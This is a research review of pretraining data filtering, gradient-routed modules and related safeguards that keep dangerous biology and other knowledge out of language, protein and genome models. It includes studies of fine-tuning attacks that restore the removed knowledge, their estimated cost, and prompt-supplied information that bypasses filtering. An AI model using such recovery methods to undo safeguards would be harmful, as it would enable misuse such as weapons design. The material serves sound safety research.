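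Chen and colleagues also tried the two in sequence. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data, although the filtering was meant to make them do worse. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the generated documents on which the larger classifier had performed so well. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover a filter's mistakes only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

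Anthropic gave the size of its trained model only as "medium". Its headline result is a 33% reduction in harmful capability, measured as accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the weapons questions correctly, 8.7 percentage points above chance, and the filtered model answered 30.8% correctly, 5.8 points above chance. Overall accuracy on these questions therefore fell by 2.9 points, or about 9% of the original accuracy.

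On the same scale, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 46% of the margin on the full set of biology questions. This comparison is rough because the two experiments differ in subject, data and model. Both suggest that filtering can prevent a model from learning a good part of what it otherwise would about a subject, with little loss elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on any of their harmless tests at the threshold they chose. They did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge, and listed that as future work.

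### Resistance to fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on the WMDP papers, the text they had built the filter to exclude, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of text. They ran four attacks of this kind on each model and averaged the results.

The filtered models' scores rose during the attack but were still below the unfiltered model's at the end. For comparison, the team also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model, which is further training that scrambles the internal signals a model produces when it reads text from the forget domain. Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, but a small amount of fine-tuning brought the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering's advantage, measured in training steps, was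 more than tenfold.

They also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons. This undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' biology scores. This may be the most useful finding for ordinary releases, because people who adapt a filtered model for innocent purposes won't restore the missing knowledge by accident. The filtered models' one weak spot was interference with their internal signals, which raised their multiple-choice scores surprisingly far but didn't work when the options were hidden. The team suspects that the interference improved the models' test-taking tricks more than their knowledge.

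Results like this depend heavily on what researchers measure. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text from the training data of a model with about one billion parameters, then measured how much medical text it took to make the model as good at predicting biomedical papers as an unfiltered model of the same size. About 100,000 tokens were enough, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used roughly 3,000 times as many without closing the gap. The two studies also differed in subject and model size, but the choice of measure probably explains much of the contrast. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by picking up its vocabulary and style, but answering a question about a particular virus usually requires a specific fact.

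*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic doubt by re-testing the published *Deep Ignorance* models with short attacks of 293 steps. (Rosati also led the work on RepNoise.) At first the filtered model learned more slowly, as expected, reaching 59% accuracy on the training examples against 69% for the unfiltered model. After a preparatory change that took little compute and didn't affect its answers, the filtered model also reached 69%. On held-out questions, the gap between the two models shrank from about 15 points to 6. The team also made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one without removing any of its knowledge.

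Rosati and colleagues support this with a mathematical argument. Two models can contain equally little information about a subject and still differ greatly in how fast they learn it, so a lack of information doesn't by itself guarantee slow learning. At one point they suggest that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once this is taken into account, which seems too strong. They ran each attack only three times, for about a thirtieth as many steps as the original test, and part of the gap on held-back questions remained. Elsewhere they write more cautiously that filtering can still be useful and that their conclusion applies to these runs. Still, the 10,000-step test didn't include their preparatory change, so its result looks less secure than it did in 2025.

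### Ten thousand steps for about fifty dollars

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) estimates that reversing this safeguard on the 6.9-billion-parameter model would cost less than $100, even with ten thousand steps. The estimate is based on O'Brien and colleagues' report that all four of their attacks took about 17 hours in total on two high-end chips. One full attack therefore takes close to 10 chip-hours, or about $50 at $5 an hour.

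At that price, each step costs half a cent, and the several hundred steps that undo most other safeguards would cost a dollar or two on the same model. Filtering can therefore be more than ten times as durable as the alternatives and still be cheap to attack. The whole attack used less than a thousandth as many tokens as the model's pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. Anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands.

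The $50 covers the attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran, but full recovery would cost more. Maiwald and colleagues treat the lost performance as recovered after 10,000 steps, although the filtered models were still behind the unfiltered one at that point. The experiment doesn't show how much longer full recovery would take. Even if it took ten times as many steps, the computing would cost about $500.

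The two teams also have different attackers in mind. Maiwald and colleagues say their estimate assumes a suitable dataset is "readily available", and add that some people may lack the skill to fine-tune a language model. O'Brien and colleagues think the dataset could be the main obstacle. Because the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, they infer that good training data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a good deal of expert help, and that truly dangerous material might be harder still to assemble. EleutherAI writes that it hopes the resistance is enough to stop "data-scarce actors", and doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited good data.

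The $50 figure fits a group that already knows the subject well or has someone else's dataset. For a person starting with neither, tens of thousands of dollars may be closer, though that number is a guess based on one research project. The WMDP papers came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research, so the expense was in choosing and labelling papers and writing questions. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort put into a dataset relates to the damage it can do, and they chose not to release the text their filter had removed. As with other safeguards, though, the cheaper case tends to matter more, because one well-prepared group can share its restored model.

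### Information supplied in the prompt

An attacker may not need to fine-tune a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of WMDP papers, then tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but when given it they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. Filtering had kept the facts out of the weights, but the models could still use facts supplied in the prompt.

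This weakness matters more as developers connect models to search tools, which can find the missing text without any help from the user. The team suggests that this adds only limited danger, because a person who can give the model a search tool can also search without the model. That argument is fair for looking up single facts, but less reassuring for a capable model that can find many sources, combine them and explain them to a beginner. A test with one abstract per question doesn't measure that ability.

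When the researchers applied circuit breaking to the filtered models, the models failed to answer the biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer. The combination also resisted attacks better than either method alone when the prompt contained worked examples, and when the researchers interfered with the model's internal signals. The two methods complement each other because filtering limits what the model knows and circuit breaking disrupts its handling of the subject. But circuit breaking is added to a finished model, and it has the usual fragility of such safeguards. When the researchers both fine-tuned a model and supplied the abstracts, none of their defences worked.

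### An attempt to teach false information

Training a model on false facts might make the true ones harder to restore than filtering alone does. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier had some success changing a model's beliefs by training it on synthetic documents, which are written by another model. O'Brien and colleagues tried this at a larger scale and had Claude rewrite the WMDP papers in two ways. One version contained errors so subtle that a non-expert would miss them. The other replaced the technical content with scrambled school-level cell biology. The team mixed these documents into the final stage of pretraining.

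Training the filtered models on false documents didn't work. It slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice test, but often raised the models' scores on other measures. The team had not expected higher scores, since a model can't learn correct facts from incorrect ones. It suspects that the documents made the model familiar enough with the language of biology to guess better, and that errors introduced one document at a time never added up to a consistent false belief. A developer who did the same could end up with a worse safeguard than filtering alone.

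### Knowledge and willingness

All of these results concern scientific knowledge. Other researchers had filtered toxic and generally harmful text from the training data of smaller models and found that this sometimes made the models easier to prompt into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether two such models of 1.7 billion parameters, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, would comply with harmful requests. Compared with the unfiltered model, the filtered one was only slightly harder to make comply by fine-tuning, and much easier to make comply with a prompt containing examples of compliance.

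To explain the difference, O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities, which are tendencies such as being rude or going along with a harmful request. Their hypothesis is that precise knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, which a developer can remove. A propensity needs no precise knowledge, so a filter has little to remove, and a model may even need to see bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. They warn that results from such small models may not apply to large ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Casper and colleagues add that filtering has done poorly on some niche scientific topics, so a subject can apparently be too narrow for filtering even when it consists of facts.

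If the hypothesis is right, filtering suits misuse that depends on rare technical knowledge, such as making biological weapons. It would do much less against fraud or harassment, because a model needs few unusual facts to write a convincing lie and learns the rest from almost all of its training data.

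## Language models trained at several sizes

The main filtering experiments so far each compared models of a single size, so they can't show whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. Suppose a filter halves what a 1-billion-parameter model learns about a subject. In a model a hundred times as large, the same filter might prevent nearly all of that learning, or the model might still learn most of the subject from text the filter missed. Researchers who train filtered and unfiltered models at six or seven sizes can at least measure whether the gap between the two grows or shrinks with size.

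Testing at several sizes can also show that a result from a small model reverses at larger scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) studied filters that remove low-quality web text, not dangerous text. It argues that filters which help at small scale may eventually perform worse than no filter, once developers have far more computing power relative to their data.

In the series described here, researchers trained most models on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a fixed amount of computing. The computing needed for training is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model ten times as large gets ten times as much text and needs 100 times as much computing. On logarithmic axes, a plot of loss against computing is close to a straight line. Researchers can use this line to convert a loss into the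 amount of computing an ordinary model would need to reach it. That amount is easier to interpret than the loss itself, because lowering the loss from 3 to 2 takes far more computing than lowering it from 10 to 9.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole page, even if only one sentence on it is about the unwanted subject. In early 2026 Rathi and Radford tried filtering individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a proxy for the unwanted subject and aimed to preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

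The training data consisted of educational web pages, and about 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token. The document filter flagged 18% of the documents, but only about half of the tokens in those were medical. It therefore discarded a lot of non-medical text and still missed medical passages in the documents it kept.

They labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal signals down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They found 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, and the label could spread to neighbouring tokens to cover a whole phrase, such as "insert the catheter". Labelling all the training data this way would have taken too much computation, so they trained a classifier with 224 million parameters to predict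 the labels.

They then compared two ways of filtering the labelled tokens:

- **Loss masking.** The model reads the medical tokens as context but gets no training in predicting them.
- **Token removal.** A placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model never reads it.

Loss masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something from the medical words in the text. Token removal prevents that but leaves gaps in the text. In tests on 521-million-parameter models, token filtering raised the loss on medical text as much as document filtering did, while doing less damage to performance on biology.

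### Compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford trained models at six sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the compute slowdown, meaning how many times less computing an unfiltered model needs to match a filtered model on the forget domain:

slowdown = C(filtered) / C(unfiltered)

C(filtered) is the compute used to train the filtered model. C(unfiltered) is the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text. A slowdown of 1 means the filter had no effect.

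The slowdown grew with model size for every kind of filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, it was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token removal. Computing rises with the square of model size in this series, so dividing the number of parameters by the square root of the slowdown gives the size of the matching unfiltered model. After document filtering, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and after token removal, about as well as one with 22 million.

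The smallest unfiltered model in the series has 61 million parameters, and training it took about 890 times less computing than training the largest. The slowdown figure of 7,000 is therefore a rough estimate that depends on extending the line to models smaller than any in the series. (The appendix lists a 13-million-parameter model, which would be small enough to test that estimate, but the paper describes it only as the basis for a classifier.) After token removal, the largest model was worse at predicting medical text than the smallest unfiltered one, so the measurements do support a slowdown of more than about 890, which is still impressive.

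Loss on medical text also makes loss masking look more effective than it is, because masking removes training on the same prediction task that the test measures. Rathi and Radford therefore gave their largest models medical exam questions. On two of the three exams, the filtered models scored close to chance, while their scores on science and other subjects outside biology hardly changed. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores on biology questions.

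They also had the models answer common health questions in their own words, and Claude graded the answers. The token-filtered models answered correctly at most a tenth as often as the ordinary model. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one answered that a cold is a lack of heat, usually below 10°C. The document-filtered model did better than the token-filtered ones, which fits its much smaller slowdown.

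### Recovery and refusals

The next test measured how much fine-tuning a safeguarded model needs to match one that never had the safeguard. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical papers and compared them with an ordinary model that had undergone RMU, the unlearning method from 2024. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with token removal needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as the RMU model. The model with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many.

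The last figure is far from the more than tenfold advantage that *Deep Ignorance* reported for document filtering. The two experiments used different subjects, filters and measures, so neither refutes the other, but the advantage of document filtering evidently varies widely.

For all the methods, restoring a larger model took a smaller share of its pretraining compute than restoring a smaller one. Larger filtered models were still harder to restore than larger models unlearned with RMU, and filtering's lead grew with model size because the share fell faster for RMU.

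A developer might also want a filtered model to decline questions about the missing subject, since it may otherwise make up an answer. Some earlier work had found that removing toxic text makes models harder to control in this way. Rathi and Radford trained their largest chat models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model learned the distinction poorly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

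The researchers suspect that a token-filtered model only has to distinguish words it was trained on from words it wasn't, which is easier than judging whether a text is toxic. Consistent with this, small token-filtered models could separate medical from non-medical text about as well as an ordinary model could, but were substantially worse than it at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse a whole blocked subject, but probably not to refuse one branch of it and discuss another.

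### How removable modules work

Filtering produces a model with a fixed gap in its knowledge, so a hospital that needs a model with virology knowledge and a public website that doesn't would have to use two separately trained models. Roland and colleagues wanted to get both models from a single training run.

Their method is a form of gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024). The gradient is the set of calculated changes, one for each weight, that would improve the model's prediction. In ordinary training, any text can change any weight. With gradient routing, text on a chosen subject mainly changes the weights set aside for that subject, so that the developer can delete them later.

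The version by Roland and colleagues, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer adds a small group of extra neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. Together, one subject's neurons form its module. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module had about 49 million weights.
2. When the model reads general text, training updates the general weights. Some of the time it also switches on a randomly chosen module, so that the general part learns to work with or without one.
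3. When the model reads virology text, it uses the general weights and the virology module together to predict the next token. Training always updates the module, but it updates the general weights only part of the time.
4. After training, the developer deletes any unwanted module by setting its weights to zero. With four modules there are 16 possible combinations.

Step 3 involves a trade-off between removing sensitive knowledge and preserving general performance. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the simplest version, in which the general weights stay frozen whenever the model reads sensitive text. In their realistic experiments, Roland and colleagues let about half of the sensitive text update the general weights, because the model also learns things from it that are useful elsewhere. They measured the trade-off on small models trained on children's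 stories, using as their score the share of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same level of skill. With full freezing, the score was 0.90 on general stories and 0.69 on removed topics. With no freezing, general performance rose to 0.97, but removal was weaker, with a score of 0.89 on removed topics.

### Results from 26 million to 800 million parameters

The stories experiment used a model of 26 million parameters and 2 million synthetic stories on 48 topics, four of which had a module. Roland and colleagues compared the modular model with five models trained separately on filtered stories, and the results were almost identical. With all the modules off, the modular model scored 0.61 on stories about deadlines and 0.69 on stories about aliens, against 0.64 and 0.69 for the filtered model. Given a story opening in which a strange whirring noise wakes a character, the modular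 model continued with a small alien when the alien module was on and with tiny robots when it was off.

Removal was much weaker for the other two topics, "Eras" and "Cultures". The model with no training on them still scored 0.90 and 0.84, presumably because it could learn most of what it needed from the remaining stories. The modular model was no better at removing them. Real safeguards face the same problem when harmless text teaches a dangerous skill. Casper and colleagues list this problem as unsolved, including how much such text a model needs to learn the skill and how that amount changes with scale.

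Roland and colleagues also increased the number of modules from 4 to 20. General performance stayed at about 0.88, while the score on removed topics rose from roughly 0.65 to 0.74. Someone still has to write the list of blocked subjects, but it can evidently be fairly long.

For the 800-million-parameter test, they used 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. They compared GRAM with filtering, an unlearning method called MaxEnt, and low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of extra weights that a developer trains on a sensitive subject after building a filtered model. To test resistance, they fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from the removed subject. The table gives averages over five combinations of kept and removed subjects.

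| Method | General text | Kept subjects | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering (five models) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM (one model) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Filtered model with adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

Unlearning again looked best until someone fine-tuned the model. The other three methods were about equally good, so a developer who plans a single public release of the weights and has accurate labels gains no safety from using modules instead of an ordinary filter. Modules and adapters save money when the developer also wants other versions of the model, such as one for vetted laboratories. GRAM is better than adapters for this because several modules work well together, whereas combining adapters made the model worse at everything.

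The scores behind these averages differ widely by subject. With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. Deleting a module therefore removed nearly all of the model's Lisp, but left it as good at predicting cybersecurity papers as an ordinary model three quarters of the way through training. Adapters gave a similar pattern, so the differences probably come from the subject rather than the method. Results on Lisp would therefore be a badly misleading guide to how well either method removes knowledge of cyberattacks.

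### The series up to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues then trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with the sensitive text always equal to 1% of the general text. According to the paper's set-up, they kept virology and removed the other three subjects, though their web summary describes virology as the removed subject. The table shows scores on the removed subjects for five of the sizes.

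| Parameters | Filtering | Filtering, after fine-tuning | GRAM | GRAM, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 1.09 |
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

Both methods removed more as the models grew, and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. Roland and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A small model improves on any subject mostly by learning ordinary language, which it can get from general text. A larger model has already mastered that, so more of its improvement depends on facts specific to the subject, which the filter removes.

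The improvement in the fine-tuning columns is less impressive than it looks, because the fine-tuning data stayed at half a million tokens for every size while the amount of sensitive text in pretraining grew with the model. Half a million tokens was about 22% of the text on each subject in an ordinary model's pretraining data at the smallest size, and about 0.2% at the largest. Roland and colleagues say the trend was expected for this reason. The result is relevant to an attacker who can find only a fixed amount of text, but an attacker with more text could use more of it on the larger model.

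The results for the two largest sizes also come from one run each, compared with three for the smaller ones. The score is a mean over three subjects, and it is a poor guide to any one of them because their scores differ so much. At 800 million parameters, Lisp almost disappeared while cybersecurity mostly stayed.

A score of 0.42 corresponds to a slowdown of about 2.4, which can't be compared directly with the figure of 7,000 because the two studies measured slowdown differently. Roland and colleagues compared each filtered model with earlier stages of an ordinary model of the same size, while Rathi and Radford compared theirs with smaller models that had finished training. The studies also removed text on different subjects and in different amounts.

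All of these modular models only predict text. Developers normally turn such a model into an assistant by instruction tuning, or fine-tuning it on examples of requests and good answers. Roland and colleagues list instruction tuning of a GRAM model as an unsolved problem and warn that it could either strengthen or erode the separation between modules. GRAM had not been used in any of Anthropic's production models, and the company, which collaborated on the research, was "not sure it ever will be".

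### Missing and wrong labels

In most of these experiments, the labels were far more accurate than a developer could expect for a dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford tested how much this matters by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random and training models of up to 521 million parameters on the resulting data. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering clearly less effective, and further increases had smaller and smaller effects.

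A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by deleting anything remotely suspicious, which removes nearly all of the medical text along with a lot of harmless text. In tests, stricter filtering brought the larger models closer to the goal of predicting medical text badly and everything else well, though every model lost some general ability. A large token classifier trained on a weaker one's labels became more accurate than the weaker one, which is encouraging for subjects with few good labels. Document classifiers didn't improve in this way.

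Gradient routing may handle text that the classifier misses better than filtering does. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Data Filtering* with selective gradient masking, an earlier method related to GRAM. The method reserves a few neurons and other components in each layer for the forget domain. Text labeled as belonging to that domain can change only those components, while unlabeled text can change every weight.

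They trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove, and left some of the Spanish unlabelled. They then measured leakage, the share of the unlabelled text that in effect reached the rest of the network:

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would give an ordinary model the same skill) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens)

In one run, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.007. With a filter, leakage is 1 by definition.

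Shilov and colleagues found that leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. At 64 million, it was between 0.005 and 0.02, even with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. They attribute this to neurons that have begun to specialise in Spanish, which absorb most of the unlabelled Spanish too. Measurements of the gradients supported this explanation. Roland and colleagues explain GRAM's advantage when labels are missing in the same way.

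The trend is encouraging, but it covers only an eightfold range of very small models. Spanish is also about as easy to tell from English as any subject could be. In a harder test, the team removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, where articles on other subjects contain plenty of biology. The method removed more biology than two filters did, including a strict one that also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. It kept more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, but the model's general knowledge was only what it would have reached with about 5% less training compute.

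Fine-tuning restored the gradient-masked model's biology knowledge after 92 million tokens, the same as for the strict filter. It took 85 million tokens for the looser filter, which deleted only biology articles, and 13 million for RMU. Although gradient masking removed the knowledge better than the looser filter, it was hardly any more resistant to tampering. The researchers ran this test at only one model size, so it can't show whether leakage from biology articles also falls as models grow.

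Roland and colleagues also used a single size, 400 million parameters, for their test with half the labels missing. GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, and filtering scored 0.85. Their full results show that fine-tuning raised GRAM's score to 0.76 and left filtering's at 0.85, which removed more than half of GRAM's advantage. Some of the knowledge from unlabelled text had therefore apparently stayed in the general weights in a form that was easy to bring back.

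Both teams also removed labels at random, but a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as documents that use unusual terms. A module then has no labelled examples of that text to learn from first. Roland and colleagues suggest studying this kind of error in future research.

### Relative and absolute capability

Most of the encouraging results in these series are relative. As models grow, filtered ones fall further behind unfiltered ones of the same size. But Roland and colleagues note that, in absolute terms, their larger models were still better at the forgotten subjects than their smaller ones. This matters because someone who downloads a filtered model can use whatever knowledge it contains, even if an unpublished, unfiltered version contains much more.

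The paper's figures show that the two measures can differ widely. Multiplying each filtered model's score by the amount of general text it was trained on gives the point in training at which an unfiltered model of the same size would have been equally good at the removed subjects.

| Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Score on removed subjects | Equivalent ordinary training (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
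| 50 million | 0.96 billion | 0.67 | 0.64 billion |
| 800 million | 16.1 billion | 0.49 | 7.9 billion |
| 5 billion | 99.4 billion | 0.42 | 42 billion |

The score improved by more than a third from the smallest model to the largest. Over the same range, the ordinary training needed to match the filtered model rose from 0.64 billion tokens on a 50-million-parameter model to 42 billion tokens on a 5-billion-parameter one, which takes about 6,500 times as much computing. The increase would have been about 10,000-fold if the score had not improved, so the better filtering offset only a small part of what the model gained from its size.

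The unfiltered 2-billion-parameter model was trained on only about 40 billion tokens. The filtered 5-billion-parameter model was therefore probably better, on average, at the removed subjects. If a harmful task required the skill of an unfiltered 1-billion-parameter model, filtering would not have stopped the 5-billion-parameter model from reaching that level, and the 50-million-parameter model would have fallen short even without filtering.

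A filtered model gets better at the forbidden subject whenever its computing grows faster than its slowdown. If computing rises 100-fold and the slowdown goes from 10 to 100, the filter is ten times as effective by the relative measure, but the larger model still has the equivalent of ten times as much ordinary training in the subject as the smaller one. Document filtering in the medical series had the same problem. Computing grew about 890-fold from the smallest model to the largest, and the largest model's slowdown was 30. Even if the filter had done nothing to the smallest model, the largest would have had the equivalent of about 30 times as much ordinary training in medicine as the smallest.

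Token removal worked much better. The largest model trained this way was worse at medical text than the smallest unfiltered model, so its skill was low in absolute as well as relative terms. Models filtered this way still improved at medicine as they grew, but more slowly. To know whether a larger one would be safe to publish, a developer would need to know how much skill a person planning harm requires, which a score for predicting medical papers doesn't measure.

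## Protein and genome models

Some AI models used in biology learn from protein and genome sequences instead of human language. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters from an alphabet of about 20. A protein language model trains by filling in hidden letters, and so learns patterns in how real proteins are built. Researchers use it to estimate whether a mutation will damage a protein, or to propose new proteins. Genome models do similar work on DNA, whose alphabet has four letters.

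Developers usually publish the weights of protein and genome models, which are much smaller than frontier systems. The gap between the models in experiments and the models people use is therefore narrow, although it is wide for language models. Developers have also used filtering in real releases.

The best-known case is Evo 2, a genome model with versions of 1, 7 and 40 billion parameters. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, it was trained on over 9.3 trillion DNA letters from more than 128,000 genomes. The developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants) but kept bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. The protein model ESM3 has an open version, *esm3-sm-open-v1*. According to its model card, its developers removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins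 from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. In both cases the developers found that the released model did worse on viruses.

These exclusions are meant to keep a model from helping someone design a more dangerous virus. Stanford researchers have already used genome models to produce working bacteriophages, and they suggested preparing for a related AI that could design viruses of vertebrates, according to Ars Technica's *Large genome models used to design new viruses* (2026). But the same ability is useful in medicine. University of Glasgow's *Protein Language Models could transform outbreak response* (2026) describes how virologists there studied whether protein models can help characterise a new virus early in an outbreak, when data are scarce. Some developers also train on viruses deliberately. *Protein Set Transformer* describes one such model and rates the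 risk as low, partly because only 0.2% of the training viruses infect humans.

### Re-tests of Evo 2

Anyone can fine-tune Evo 2 on the viruses its developers left out of its training data. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people and set aside 12 others for testing. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy on bacteriophages.

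The first measure was perplexity, roughly the number of letters a model is choosing between at each position. Random guessing among the four DNA letters gives a perplexity of 4. In the November 2025 version of the paper, revised in March 2026, the released Evo 2 had a median perplexity of 3.83 on the 12 unseen viruses, hardly better than guessing. Fine-tuning on human viruses lowered this to 3.55 and fine-tuning on bacteriophages lowered it to 3.73, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. On the 110 viruses used for fine-tuning, perplexity fell to 2.16, though much of that drop may be memorisation.

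Black and colleagues also used the models to pick out mutations that help the Covid-19 virus escape antibodies. None of the models had been trained on that virus. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1, the model fine-tuned on human viruses reached 0.59, and the other two did no better than guessing. EVEscape, an existing tool built for this task, scored 0.8. They conclude that excluding data is unlikely to be a fully robust safeguard. That seems right, but the ability they recovered was slight, and EVEscape already makes this particular prediction better.

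The researchers had no copy of Evo 2 trained with the missing viruses included. Maiwald and colleagues point out that, without one, we don't know how well the model would have done if its developers had filtered nothing. A perplexity of 3.55 could therefore mean that most of the lost ability had come back, or very little of it.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) compared Evo 2 with ESM-2, a protein model whose developers did not filter out viruses, in place of an unfiltered twin. They had each model rank mutations in human viruses by their likely effect and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. A rank correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 would be none. Evo 2's correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after about 29 hours of fine-tuning on one high-end chip, close to ESM-2's score. However,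 this is a low bar because ESM-2 is itself fairly poor at viral proteins.

More surprisingly, a simple statistical readout of Evo 2's internal signals scored 0.159 without any fine-tuning of the model. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the model already contained knowledge about viral mutations despite the filter, though I would discount that interpretation somewhat.

The same readout got about two thirds of that score when applied to a general language model with no training on DNA sequences. Much of the result therefore probably came from the labelled mutations used to fit the readout.

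Fine-tuning a model like this takes some skill, but language models can help with it, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. GovAI cites both re-tests as evidence that filtering slows or deters attackers but does not block them outright.

### The same model with and without viral proteins

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues made the missing comparison for protein models. They trained models with the ESM-2 architecture at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 50 million protein sequences from a public database. Every model trained on the same amount of data, about 315 billion tokens, where a token is essentially one amino acid.

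The team compared unfiltered models with models trained under four filters, each wider than the last. The narrowest removed virus families that infect humans (0.11% of the sequences). The next removed families that infect any eukaryote (0.26%), much as Evo 2's developers had done, and the third removed all viruses (0.88%). The widest also removed proteins from other organisms that resemble viral ones (4.8% in all). At 3 billion parameters, the team trained only the unfiltered model and the two with the widest filters.

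The team then ran three tests on the models. The first measured their loss when predicting hidden amino acids in proteins kept out of training. The second compared their rankings of mutations with laboratory results from 31 experiments on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins. The third used the models' internal signals to predict which distant parts of a protein touch once it folds. The table shows how removing all viruses changed the results of the first two tests on viral proteins.

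| Parameters | Increase in loss | Change in rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

An increase of 0.173 in loss means that the largest filtered model gave the correct amino acid roughly 16% less probability than its unfiltered counterpart. The changes in rank correlation are statistically significant only at the two largest sizes. In the folding test, precision on viral proteins fell by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and by 2.8 at 3 billion. Loss on non-viral proteins changed by at most 0.008, so the filter was highly selective.

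As in the language-model series, the effect of filtering grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster. From the smallest model to the largest, rank correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. The larger filtered models still did better on these mutations than the smaller ones.

Removing the proteins that resemble viral ones made no measurable difference at the two smallest model sizes. At 3 billion parameters, it increased the damage to viral prediction by about half. Larger models seem to learn more about viruses from similar harmless material, a mild version of the problem Siddiqui and colleagues warned about. A developer who tested only the small models would have concluded that removing the similar proteins didn't help.

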